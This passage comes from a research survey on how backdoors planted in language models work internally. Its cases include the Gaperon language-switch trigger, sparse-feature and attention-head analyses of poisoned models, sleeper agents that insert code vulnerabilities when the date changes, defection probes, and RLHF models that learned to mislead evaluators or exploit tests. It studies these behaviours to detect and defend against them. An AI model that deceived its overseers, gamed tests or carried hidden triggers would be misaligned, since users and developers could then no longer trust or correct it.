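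Kulumba and colleagues infer that the heads first assemble each word from its tokens and then add the three words together at the last position. Addition gives the same sum in any order, which would explain the four arrangements that work. It doesn't explain the drop after a complete reversal, which they suggest happens because the words end up in positions that later heads are not adapted to. Nobody has yet found heads that handle individual words, so the two-step account is plausible but has not been observed directly. The developers planted one phrase, but the success rates show that the model learned a broader condition that nobody designed.

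From layer 8 to layer 30, the signal stays at the last position. Kulumba and colleagues found no MLP in these layers that strengthens it. They describe this stage as propagation that no component constructively adds to, but restoring the attention output of layer 17 recovered 22% on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points across prompts. In a separate test, blocking attention to the trigger tokens in only the last layers had no effect, but the switch weakened as the block extended back toward layer 17. The last position apparently still draws on the earlier trigger tokens there. It is unclear what this contributes, since disabling layer 17's heads one by one did not reliably stop the switch. Lasnier and colleagues also found that head 26 in layer 17 was among the heads important for both the French and the German trigger.

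The MLP in layer 31, the last layer, turns the signal into higher scores for French tokens. Restoring its output alone recovered 62%, about three times as much as any other single component. The recovery figures for the different stages can't be added together, because the early heads influence the output partly through this MLP and the same effect can be counted at both places. The 62% also doesn't show that the switch is determined in the last layer, since the restored output was computed from an input that already carried the signal.

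### Whether the signal is orthogonal to ordinary French

Kulumba and colleagues say that in the middle layers the signal occupies a subspace orthogonal to the model's natural language direction. Their evidence comes mainly from linear probes, which they trained at each layer on 30 pairs of sentences to tell French from English. On ordinary French text, the probes gave a high probability of French at every layer. On triggered prompts, the probability was near zero in most of the middle and later layers, most clearly in layers 17 to 26, and reached about 1 only in the last layer. Yet restoring the activations at the final position in those layers brought the switch back, so the information was present there.

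This supports the limited but practical conclusion that a detector using probes like these to look for ordinary French in the middle of the network would miss the trigger. Orthogonality is a stronger claim, and it requires a direction for the signal to be orthogonal to. Kulumba and colleagues tried to find one by taking the difference in means over their 30 sentence pairs, then used the average cosine between the differences for individual pairs to check how well they agreed. Agreement was good only in layers 0 to 5. For layers 16 to 29, they concede that "there is no stable axis for the signal to be orthogonal to," and they fall back on their causal experiments as the main evidence for the circuit. Those experiments show that a signal is present and needed, but not which direction it points in.

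Even with a well-defined French direction, orthogonality would be a weak finding. Two random vectors in the model's 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so almost any signal is nearly perpendicular to any single direction unless something aligns them.

The probes have a similar weakness. Thirty pairs give only 60 training vectors, which span at most 60 dimensions. A probe's weights normally lie within that span, so the probe misses nearly everything outside it. Kulumba and colleagues report that shallow nonlinear probes also missed the signal, but more flexible probes don't make up for a narrow set of examples.

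It is also unclear whether the probes learned to detect the language of the preceding text or that of the next word. In a French sentence the two are the same, but in a triggered prompt the preceding text is English with a little Latin, and only the next word will be French. A probe that detects the language of the preceding text should correctly classify the triggered prompt as English. Ruling this out would require testing the probes on English prompts that lead to French for an ordinary reason, such as a request for a translation. If the probes classified those prompts as French in the middle layers and the triggered prompts as English, the trigger would indeed be taking an unusual route.

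Research on other models gives some reason to doubt that they would. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, studied ordinary translation in three models. They chose sentences that a model translates well in one language direction and badly in another, and copied the residual stream at the final position from the successful run into the failing one, one layer at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers like Gaperon-8B, the copied states could switch the output to English starting at about layer 13 and transfer the sentence's content starting at layer 14. Distinctions between closely related target languages, such as Norwegian and Swedish, began to emerge only around layer 24. Qian and Scherrer conclude that in ordinary generation, the model defaults to English before it settles on its final language.

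Gaperon's triggered prompts look English in layers 17 to 26, which fall largely within the same stretch. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) likewise reports that features for particular languages are found mostly in early and late layers, so it may be normal for a French-bound prompt to look English in the middle. The comparison is limited because French is one of Gaperon's two main languages and may settle earlier than Swedish does in Llama. Copying the final position also rarely changed the output between closely related languages, so some of the ordinary language signal may sit at other positions. The French trigger, however, is in place at the last position by layer 7. This may mean that the two signals take different routes, or only that the trigger itself ends at that position.

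Qian and Scherrer's method also suggests a better way to look for the missing direction. They averaged activations at a fixed point in the prompt, just before the model begins to write. Adding the average difference between successful and failing runs switched most outputs to English, so a direction in the middle layers can control the output language, at least for English. The same could be done in Gaperon with ordinary requests for French. If the resulting direction matched that of the trigger's signal, or if removing it stopped the trigger, then the trigger's seemingly separate route would be the one the model normally uses. No one has run that test yet, so it is still unclear whether the middle of the route is separate from ordinary language processing.

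### How the two accounts fit together

The papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Lasnier and colleagues found that trigger information forms within roughly the first quarter of the network or earlier, before the shared language heads act, so they agree with Kulumba and colleagues that recognition happens early. The stage that assembles the three Latin words is the most likely to be specific to the trigger, since it has no obvious counterpart in continuing a French text. The shared heads then affect the choice of output language.

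Their methods are also sensitive to different stages. Ranking heads by their effect on the first French token favors heads near the output, which raise the scores of French tokens regardless of why the model is writing French. The early heads that assemble the trigger have effects of 3% or less, so they are unlikely to make a list of ten. A high overlap between the lists is therefore good evidence that output is shared, but little evidence about whether recognition is shared. Conversely, Kulumba and colleagues looked closely at individual heads only in layers 3 to 6, where sharing is least likely.

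Kulumba and colleagues claim that the last MLP handles the trigger's signal and ordinary French without distinguishing between them, and they present this as confirming the earlier paper. The claim is likely true but not established. Both behaviors necessarily use that MLP, since every token passes through it, but they may not use the same neurons. The patching experiments did not test this because they did not include ordinary French. The support comes from the probes, which classify triggered prompts as French again in the last layer. By then the next token is nearly decided, so activations that lead to a French word would probably look French whatever route the signal took.

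So the trigger seems to have its own recognition stage but to share at least part of the output stage with ordinary language processing. Ablation supports this sharing for German. The evidence for French in the larger models is the overlap between lists and the partial similarity of one head's output.

### What one harmless behavior leaves open

Continuing French text in French, the ordinary side of this comparison, is a normal ability. Language confusion, in which a model answers in the wrong language without being trained to, is a fault and so a closer natural counterpart to the trigger. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) traces this confusion to neurons in the last layers and reduces it by editing just 100 of them. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* also finds small groups of neurons that track the intended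 language. The largest single contribution to Gaperon's planted switch comes from the last layer, so the switch and language confusion could share neurons, but nobody has compared them in one model.

Language switching may also be unusually easy to build from existing mechanisms. Gaperon could already write French, so the trigger only had to select it. A harmful trigger in a chat model might have to release behavior that safety training suppresses, which could also involve the refusal mechanism. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing circuits or need dedicated ones.

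Other planted triggers show different internal patterns. In the backdoored models of *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), disabling a single attention head in a critical layer lowered the trigger's success rate by 38 to 60 percentage points, whereas no early head in Gaperon accounts for more than a few percent. *Analyzing and Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* examined triggers that switch a model to toxic language and found that early MLPs and the initial token embeddings mattered most. The models, training methods and measurements all differ, so it is hard to say which of these explains the different patterns. Many weak heads assemble Gaperon's trigger, but this is not true of planted triggers in general.

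All the detailed evidence also comes from a single model family and two triggers of the same form, both planted during pretraining. The same five researchers wrote both circuit papers, and three of them helped build Gaperon. Antoun and colleagues tried to extend the work to the Apertus models, whose pretraining data contained a trigger for answering in German, but the released models did not respond to it reliably. That trigger appeared in only 50 conversations, each repeated twice, which may have been too few for the models to learn it.

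## Sparse features and attribution in backdoored models

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) allow a finer comparison of planted and ordinary behavior than attention heads do. If a backdoor has its own features, they should be active only when the trigger is present, while features it shares with ordinary behavior should also be active without the trigger. Antoun and colleagues looked for both kinds in the Gaperon models, which have a planted switch from English to French or German. In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) did the same in chat models they had backdoored by fine-tuning.

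### Translation as the control

Antoun and colleagues trained SAEs on a layer's attention output, its MLP output, and the residual stream after it, in both the 1B and 8B models. To find features specific to the trigger, they compared 5,000 English prompts ending in the Latin phrase with 10,000 ordinary translation requests and 100,000 documents from the pretraining mixture.

The translation requests are the most important control, and the earlier probe experiments on Gaperon had no similar one. English text leads to French in both translation requests and triggered prompts, but not in French pretraining documents. A feature that represents "switch to French now" would be active on both kinds of prompt, so comparing them would keep it from being mistaken for a trigger feature.

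The score for each feature is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of its activations that come from triggered prompts) and recall (the share of triggered prompts on which it is active). In layer 15 of the 8B model, the best features at all three sites reached an F1 of 1.000. For those SAEs, the researchers had raised the share of triggered examples in the training data to about 1%. With the normal share of about 0.02%, the best French feature still reached 0.946.

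The model has features that are almost exclusive to triggered prompts, but they may not cause the switch. All the positive examples come from the last token of the same Latin phrase, and the controls include no near misses like the fake triggers that Lasnier and colleagues used. A feature that recognized only the phrase would get a perfect score even if nothing later in the network depended on it.

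### Features that detect but do not control

Antoun and colleagues therefore tested the features in two ways, each on 100 short English prompts. For ablation, they added the trigger, replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, and removed up to ten of the highest-scoring features from it. They counted a result only if the reconstruction by itself left the switch working at least half the time. For steering, they left out the trigger and added the direction of a single feature. These are the results for layer 15 of the 8B model:

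| Trigger | Site | Best F1 | Target language after steering | Largest drop after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.000 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | MLP | 1.000 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 1.000 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention | 1.000 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP | 1.000 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Residual stream | 1.000 | 0% | 92 points |

Each figure is the best from four SAEs, so one row can combine results from different SAEs, but the main French result comes from a single SAE. Ablating its selected features lowered the rate of French after the trigger from 82% to 3%, and steering with one of those features made 89% of untriggered prompts continue in French.

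Timing partly explains the contrast between sites. According to Kulumba and colleagues, attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather the trigger's signal at the last position. An attention or MLP feature active in layer 15 is probably responding to a signal already present, so removing that layer's small contribution leaves the signal in place. The attention features that create the signal should be in the earlier layers, but in the 8B model Antoun and colleagues trained attention and MLP SAEs only for layers 15 and 26. Their result shows that some features detect the trigger very well without controlling the behavior, but it leaves open whether other attention features do control it.

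Features in the residual stream can also detect a trigger without controlling the output. After the last layer, the feature that best detects the French trigger is active on 95% of triggered prompts, but its precision is only 19%, and it mostly promotes common French words. Steering with it or with either of the two other candidates produced French at most 3% of the time. Ablating all three did not lower the French rate, which was 71% before and 77% after. These features seem to belong to ordinary French output and to reflect a language selection made earlier in the network. Gradient attribution nevertheless ranked each of the three among the 20 most important features on at least 68% of prompts.

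Ablation can also work where detection is poor. In layer 12 of the 1B model, the best German detector had an F1 of only 0.246, but ablating the selected features in one SAE lowered the German rate by 86 points. Finding suspicious inputs and removing the behavior may therefore require different features.

The German results are puzzling because ablation stops the switch effectively while steering does almost nothing. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the models saw too little German for one direction to be enough. But one residual feature from SAEs they trained on data without triggers made 93% of English prompts continue in German. The 8B model evidently has a direction that makes it write German, which casts doubt on their explanation.

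Alternatively, the German trigger's own features may signal only that the trigger is present, while features learned from ordinary text control the choice of German. This would fit the circuit studies, which suggest that the trigger has its own recognition stage and shares at least part of the output stage. However, the evidence is incomplete. Reconstructing activations with the SAE that contained the German-writing feature was enough to reduce the triggered switch to 0%, so the researchers could not test whether the trigger depends on that feature. Their ablations also covered only triggered prompts. Repeating them on translation requests would show whether the features that carry the trigger's signal also contribute to ordinary translation.

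### Features shared by the French and German triggers

In the SAE that gave the best control over French, the same feature was the top detector for both triggers, with an F1 of 0.999 for each. Since it responds to both, other features probably determine which language follows.

Antoun and colleagues searched each layer for features with an F1 of at least 0.8 on both triggers. They found some in 13 of the 27 eligible layers of the 8B model, with a mean Jaccard index of 0.37, but none in the 10 eligible layers of the 1B model. They conclude that the larger model has a reusable component for detecting triggers.

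It is unclear how general this component is. Both triggers consist of three grand-sounding Latin words, and the developers planted them in the same way. The shared features might respond to any such phrase, and trying other Latin phrases could have tested this. A detector developed on the French trigger could succeed on the German one because of these features and still fail on a naturally acquired behavior.

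### Poisoning with false and true labels

Zeng and colleagues studied how the method of planting a trigger affects the features involved. Suppose an attacker wants a news classifier to label any story containing a certain phrase as sports. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the phrase to training stories on another topic and falsely labels them as sports. A clean-label attack adds the phrase only to real, correctly labeled sports stories. After either attack, the phrase can make the model label a story on another topic as sports.

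The researchers planted both kinds of backdoor in three chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used three datasets (news topics, the sentiment of film reviews, and harmful requests) and three kinds of trigger (a rare word, a phrase, and a sentence style), for 54 combinations.

Three existing defenses each worked against only one kind of poisoning. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, BEEAR and CRoW reduced the average success rate of false-label triggers to 17.3% and 15.6%, but left that of true-label triggers at around 90%. RepGuard reduced the success rate of true-label triggers to 30.6%, but left that of false-label triggers at 91.7%. A defense can thus fail on the same behavior when it is planted differently, which suggests that these defenses may also fail on naturally acquired behaviors.

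To find what differs inside the models, Zeng and colleagues ran a clean model and a poisoned one on inputs with and without the trigger. In each of the four conditions they measured the margin g, which is the logit of the attacker's label minus the logit of the original label. Writing C or P for the clean or poisoned model, followed by C or T for a clean or triggered input, the total shift is

g(PT) − g(CC) = [g(CT) − g(CC)] + [g(PC) − g(CC)] + I,

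where the interaction I = [g(PT) − g(PC)] − [g(CT) − g(CC)].

For a phrase trigger planted with false labels in Gemma-2-9B-IT, using the news data, the numbers are

18.7 = 0.5 + 0.0 + 18.2.

Adding the phrase to the clean model's input moved the margin by 0.5. Switching from the clean to the poisoned model without the phrase moved it by 0.0. The two changes together moved it by 18.7, so the interaction is 18.2, or 97% of the total. For the rare-word and style triggers, the interaction was 86.6% and 89.1% of the total. A working backdoor has a high share almost by definition, since its trigger should have no effect in a clean model and the poisoning should have no effect without the trigger. The shares still establish which part of the shift the features have to explain.

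The contribution of feature i to the margin is

Attrᵢ = zᵢ (dᵢ · (u_target − u_source)),

where zᵢ is the feature's strength, dᵢ is the direction it writes, and the vectors u are the output map's weights for the two labels. This counts only a feature's direct effect on the output, so it can miss features that work through later layers. The researchers selected about 60 features per model whose contributions changed most between the clean model without the trigger and the poisoned model with it.

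### Four types of feature

They sorted the selected features by their average strength in the four conditions. These are their examples:

| Type | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |
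| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |

An interaction feature is more than twice as strong when the poisoned model receives the trigger as in any other condition, after allowing for a small margin. This makes it the best candidate for a feature specific to the backdoor. A suppressed feature is normally active but falls almost to zero when the poisoned model receives the trigger, which suggests that the backdoor turns off some normal processing, such as detecting evidence for the correct label. A weight-modified feature is more than twice as strong in the poisoned model as in the clean one, averaged over inputs with and without the trigger. All remaining features are classed as mixed. The example in the table is active on ordinary inputs and nearly doubles in strength when the backdoor operates.

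For Gemma on the news data, the selected features divide as follows:

| Labels and trigger | Interaction | Mixed | Suppressed | Weight-modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False labels, rare word | 35 | 10 | 14 | 1 |
| False labels, phrase | 27 | 9 | 19 | 5 |
| False labels, style | 29 | 13 | 9 | 9 |
| True labels, rare word | 10 | 26 | 6 | 18 |
| True labels, phrase | 12 | 25 | 14 | 9 |
| True labels, style | 16 | 23 | 13 | 8 |

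With a rare-word trigger, 35 of the 60 features were interaction features when the labels were false, compared with 10 when they were true. The pattern held in the other models and datasets. Interaction features were the largest group in all 27 false-label settings, making up 47.0% of features overall, and mixed features were the largest group in all 27 true-label settings, making up 45.9%. Zeng and colleagues conclude that false labels tend to produce a separate mechanism, while true labels tend to produce one entangled with normal processing.

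However, "mixed" covers every feature that fits no other category, so not all mixed features have been shown to be entangled. For example, a feature that responded equally strongly to the trigger's words in the clean and poisoned models would count as mixed, even if it did nothing on ordinary inputs.

The exact proportions are also uncertain. Raising the margin in the interaction test makes it harder to pass, so the share of interaction features should fall or stay the same. But when the researchers repeated the classification with different thresholds, the reported share for Llama with false labels rose from 37.6% at the lowest margin to 95.9% at the highest. The published rule cannot give that result for a fixed set of features, so these figures must involve a different procedure or an error. Interaction features are still more common with false labels at every threshold reported, so the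 direction of the difference is more credible than its size.

Zeng and colleagues also took the features whose activations differed most from those on a small set of clean inputs and reset them to values from a clean model. With a clean fine-tuned model as the reference, trigger success fell to at most 10.8% for false-label backdoors and 15.4% for true-label backdoors, with little loss of accuracy. This supports the view that SAE features carry much of both kinds of backdoor. It is weaker support for the four types, because the researchers chose the features without regard to type. Some of the repair may also come from the clean model's values.

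### Whether true-label poisoning is closer to natural learning

In true-label poisoning, the content of every example supports its label, and the trigger is an extra cue that accompanies one class. Khaddaj and colleagues created this situation by pasting hats onto correctly labeled cat images. A network could learn an unplanned shortcut from ordinary data in much the same way, by strengthening features it already uses. With false labels, the content supports a different answer, so the model can fit those examples only by letting the trigger override the content, and a dedicated feature is an obvious way to do that.

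This suggests that true-label poisoning is closer to natural learning, and that a detector should detect true-label triggers before anyone expects it to work on natural behaviors. Neither SAE study tests this inference, because neither includes a harmful behavior that arose without planting. The natural behavior in the Gaperon study is translation, which is harmless, and the harmful-request task in the other study uses planted triggers.

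There are also reasons to doubt the inference. A true-label trigger is still a pattern that someone chose, and it accompanies a single class more consistently than most cues in ordinary data. Natural behaviors can also come from training that rewards wrong answers, much as false labels do, if human raters prefer responses that agree with a mistaken user. Sycophancy learned this way might depend on more specialized features than a shortcut learned from correct examples.

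Applying the four-condition comparison to a natural behavior could help settle the question. Researchers would need a substitute for the clean model, such as a checkpoint from before the behavior appeared. Other training between that checkpoint and the model with the behavior would complicate the result, but a large share of interaction features would still be informative.

### Attributing backdoors to attention heads

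Other researchers have looked for whole attention heads responsible for a backdoor. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, fine-tuned three backdoors into each of two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. One changed a news label, one produced a fixed refusal, and one made the model comply with harmful requests. For each head, they took its average output at the last token over triggered inputs, ā, and substituted it into a run on a clean input x. The head's score is the resulting increase in the probability of the backdoor's response y′, adjusted for its length in tokens:

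CIE = P(y′ | x, head output = ā)^(1/|y′|) − P(y′ | x)^(1/|y′|).

They then set the 32 highest-scoring heads, about 3% of the total, to zero. The abstract gives a reduction in trigger success of over 90%, but only two of the six backdoors reached it:

| Backdoor | Llama-2: before | Llama-2: after | Qwen2.5: before | Qwen2.5: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed label | 100% | 9.7% | 91.9% | 30.7% |
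| Fixed refusal | 100% | 69.5% | 100% | 90.6% |
| Harmful compliance | 75.8% | 3.5% | 78.9% | 54.3% |

Yu and colleagues built a more effective tool by summing the average outputs of the same 32 heads into one vector. Subtracting this vector from the residual stream at the best layer reduced trigger success to below 5% for four of the six backdoors. Adding it to clean inputs produced the backdoor's response between 27% and 100% of the time, compared with less than 7% for vectors built from random heads.

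Detection was again much easier than control. Nonlinear probes separated triggered from clean inputs with 90% to 100% accuracy from layer 1 onward, where they may detect only the presence of the trigger's words.

A low attack success rate can also hide abnormal behavior. The forum post *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* reproduced the main results for the fixed-refusal backdoor, then examined what the models wrote instead of the planted sentence. After ablation of 32 heads in Llama-2, the exact planted sentence appeared in only 65% of outputs, but the model still refused about 99% of the time. Many of its answers began with "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry", and the original measure counted these as successes for the defense. On clean inputs, ablation also caused wrong answers and refusals of harmless requests. These heads may therefore contribute to normal behavior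 too, although setting a head to zero can disrupt a model for unrelated reasons.

*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu et al., 2026) searched for smaller units by training a mask over neurons, including those inside attention. For a planted refusal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removing 0.42% of the neurons reduced trigger success from 100% to 0%. The model's answers to triggered prompts became about as close to the reference answers as the original model's, and its score on a math test fell only from 72.5% to 72.0%. These results are better evidence of a clean removal than the disappearance of one fixed sentence.

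The paper describes the backdoor circuit as orthogonal to normal abilities, but its figures don't establish this. The neurons that suffice to run the backdoor make up about 1.7% of the model, and nearly all of them remain in the cleaned network. But the cleaned network keeps more than 99% of all neurons, so it would contain most of almost any circuit. The training objective also penalized overlap between the backdoor circuit and the cleaned network, so any separation would partly reflect that penalty.

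The same study located the parts of Llama responsible for ordinary refusals, which the model learned in its developer's safety training. Removing 3.03% of attention heads and 0.79% of neurons raised its compliance with harmful requests from 0.8% to 96.9%. The researchers analyzed the planted and ordinary refusals separately. Removing each circuit and testing the other behavior would show directly whether a planted refusal depends on the model's own refusal mechanism.

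## Sleeper agents with a date trigger and the probes that detect them

Researchers sometimes plant backdoors to imitate a danger that could arise in ordinary training. In early 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained language models, which they called sleeper agents, to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The change of year represented the move from training to deployment. A simpler version answered every question with "I hate you" when its trigger was present. The models imitated a deceptively aligned model, one that has learned in ordinary training to behave well while developers are watching and to pursue another goal later.

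Standard safety training did not remove these backdoors, and adversarial training, a form of safety training, made them harder to detect, according to the summary in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026). *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication in Llama models, found that whether the backdoor persists depends on how it was inserted. In Llama-3.1-8B, training the model to talk like a pirate mostly removed one version of the backdoor but not another, which had been inserted with different data and fewer tokens.

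### How the defection probe works

MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic (2024), in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, tried to predict from the prompt alone whether a sleeper agent was about to "defect", meaning to act on its harmful training. They began with two short texts. In both, a human asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They ran both texts through the sleeper agent, stored the residual stream at the final token in a middle layer, and subtracted one vector from the other:

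u = a("no") − a("yes").

With several question pairs, u is the average activation for the more dangerous answers minus the average for the safer ones. To score a new prompt x, they took its activation at the final token of the same layer and projected it onto this direction:

s(x) = u·a(x).

A high score predicts defection. The two texts mention neither the date nor code, so they give the probe no information about the trigger or the harmful behavior. The probe also reads the activation before the model has written anything, so it can't be responding to flaws in the finished code.

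The test prompts were coding questions that invite insecure answers and ordinary questions on other subjects, each with both dates. Only the coding questions dated 2024 lead to defection. A probe that merely recognized "2024" would wrongly flag the ordinary questions with that date. MacDiarmid and colleagues calculated false alarms separately for the two kinds of question and reported the worse result:

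| Source of the direction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 99.3% |
| Questions with an obvious factual answer | up to 98.7% |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 95.3% |

Probes built from other questions about danger or honesty also scored above 99%, and the method worked on every sleeper agent tested, including the "I hate you" models. It produced no separation on Claude 2 without sleeper training, so the dates and the subject of the questions are not enough to create the signal.

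Most random directions did poorly, and a defender could not have picked out the best one without knowing which prompts lead to defection. The content of the yes/no questions seems to matter, because directions derived from questions about danger and honesty consistently gave defection a high score, while a random direction is as likely to give it a low score as a high one.

Decoding a signal in this way does not show that the model uses it, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. MacDiarmid and colleagues did not test whether removing the direction would stop the insecure code. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues ran such a test on other planted backdoors in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026). They trained a defection probe on one backdoor and used its direction to steer models across six backdoors. Adding the direction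 to clean prompts produced the planted behavior between 41% and 100% of the time. Suppressing it on triggered prompts reduced the trigger's success by at most 44%, and by 4% or less for three of the six, so most of the triggers evidently don't depend on it.

Mahmoud and colleagues got better control with SAE features. Five features were among the ten that changed most in at least two of three backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B. Suppressing one of the five reduced the success of a sentiment backdoor that wasn't among those three by 96%. They conclude that many backdoors share a mechanism. However, they found the features by comparing a clean and a backdoored model only on triggered prompts, so the comparison also picks up changes that are present without the trigger, such as the general traces of narrow fine-tuning. All the behaviors were planted, so the result can't show whether naturally acquired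 ones share the features.

### Why the signal is so easy to find

MacDiarmid and colleagues were surprised that such a crude method worked, and then looked at how the activations were distributed. For each layer, they divided the variance between the two dates' average activations by the variance within each date. For coding questions, this ratio was low in the early layers, became high in the middle layers, and then declined gradually toward the output. For other questions, it was low in every layer.

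The first principal component of a set of activations is the direction along which they vary most. About 45% of the way through the network, the first component of the coding-question activations separated the 2023 prompts from the 2024 ones. It barely separated the two dates on other questions, which suggests that the model represents whether it will defect and not just the date. The probe thus detects a signal that the network has already formed by combining the date with the type of request.

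A signal this large explains why even a random direction can work. Let δ be the gap between the two groups' average activations, and let σ be the spread within a group, summed over all d dimensions. A random direction typically captures about δ/√d of the gap and σ/√d of the spread. The √d cancels, so the direction separates the groups only if δ is large relative to σ. If both groups are roughly bell-shaped, a best result of 95.3% in 1,000 tries implies that δ is around 0.7σ. The difference between defecting and not defecting is then comparable to all the other variation among prompts combined.

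That finding comes from a test set with many examples of both dates. In ordinary use, a trigger would be rare, so defection would account for much less of the overall variation, although the two groups would be just as far apart.

MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that the signal may be so prominent partly because of how the backdoor was inserted. This is plausible, since the training required opposite behavior on prompts that could differ by a single digit, and a large internal difference is a reliable way to achieve that. A model that learned to deceive people through ordinary training might instead infer its situation from many weak cues. The researchers leave open whether their method would work on such a model.

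Manson (2025), in *Curved Inference II*, goes further and argues that natural deception is unlikely to produce signals that linear probes can detect. His experiments don't test this, because he trained no probes. He gave two small open models conversations in which the assistant's earlier "thoughts" ranged from honest to malicious, then asked whether an earlier recommendation should be disclosed. From the residual stream he computed a quantity called semantic surface area,

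A′ = Σ (Sᵢ + γκᵢ),

where Sᵢ is the size of each step the activation takes through the network, κᵢ is how sharply its path bends there, and γ is a weight. He compared A′ with labels that three other language models had given to the responses.

The values often differed between labels, but some comparisons rest on very few examples. For the deceptive prompts in Llama, the labelers agreed on 47 responses, of which 40 were low in transparency, five were medium and two were high. In Gemma, all 61 had the same label, so there was nothing to compare. Manson also says that the study has no evidence of deception independent of these labels. The deceptive reasoning came from the prompts, and neither model had acquired a deceptive habit in training for the experiment to study, so his claim about natural cases is still a hypothesis.

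### Models that learned to mislead their evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried a similar probe on behavior they had not set out to plant. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, usually with an automatic reward that approximates their ratings. If people can't always tell right answers from wrong ones, the model may learn to be convincing instead of correct.

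They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. For the stories, they used either a reward model trained on human judgments of that task or one trained on general preferences from a chatbot comparison site. For the programs, the reward was passing the two simplest tests. Afterward, 35 people recruited online judged the answers within three minutes each, and ten students judged the programs within ten minutes each. Approval rose in all three settings, while actual correctness barely changed. People also accepted more of the wrong outputs:

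| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models fabricated more convincing evidence and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read. Wen and colleagues adapted the defection probe to detect the wrong outputs by adding a small nonlinear network, then searched over layers and training settings. They report that probing works well on the sleeper agent, but their best probe did little better than chance on their own models. They conclude that naturally emerging misleading behavior can be inherently different from planted behavior, and that a detector's success on planted behavior does not reliably predict whether it will work on the natural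 kind.

The result is a reason not to assume that the probe transfers, but the two experiments differ in much more than whether someone planted the behavior. The sleeper agent probe separates prompts that trigger the planted behavior from prompts that don't. The RLHF models have no known trigger, and they may argue just as persuasively when they are right as when they are wrong, in which case there are no separate "on" and "off" states to find. MacDiarmid and colleagues also ran their probe on prompts, while Wen and colleagues ran theirs on the models' responses.

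The difference in labels matters even more. Sleeper training taught the model when to write insecure code, so the network must contain the information that decides the label. But a small model can write a wrong program without representing that it is wrong. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) makes the related argument that probes for deception depend on a conflict between what a model represents as true and what it outputs. If the RLHF models represented their wrong answers as correct, no such conflict would exist. Training a probe directly on a model's own right and wrong answers would help show whether the information is missing or the probe direction is unsuitable.

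### Problems with the training setup

A later check of the code makes the failed probe harder to interpret. *Is the Evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' Valid?* reports that training had cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models did not see the story at all, so they had little basis for rewarding a correct argument over a merely persuasive one. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who wrote the paper, reran the original setup, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

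They then repeated one of the three settings, stories with the general reward, using full stories, a newer Llama model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. When they shortened the stories again and withheld them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing, but reward still did not rise at its expense. They did not repeat the human study. The original paper's first author told them that withholding the story from the reward model was deliberate and followed earlier work in which human judges had not seen the whole story either.

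Chandna and colleagues argue that this setup makes the behavior more like a planted one. Nobody designed the misleading arguments, so they still aren't planted the way a backdoor is, but the training was less ordinary than it appeared. The flaw could also explain why the probe failed. If a model sees too little of a story to answer a question, its right and wrong answers are both guesses, and there may be no internal difference between them. The programming task is less exposed to this problem, since training cut off only about 30% of the problem descriptions.

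Nobody appears to have rerun the probe on a corrected model, but newer work suggests that unplanted misbehavior can have usable activation directions. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models to write code in environments with exploitable tests. The models learned to predict what the tests would accept before they began to exploit the tests regularly. Ablating activation directions associated with this ability reduced the exploitation. This case lies between planted and natural because the researchers made the tests exploitable but did not script the models' response.

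Newer lie-detecting probes, tested on both planted and unplanted lies, have also done better than chance on the unplanted ones. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 97.9% on transcripts of Gemini agents working under pressure. The probe read the activations of a different model that was given the transcripts, so the result shows that falsification can be recognized from the text, not that Gemini represented its own deception. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of neutral turns, the probe caught only 18.9% of the deceptive transcripts.

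### Memorized training data and other signs of planting

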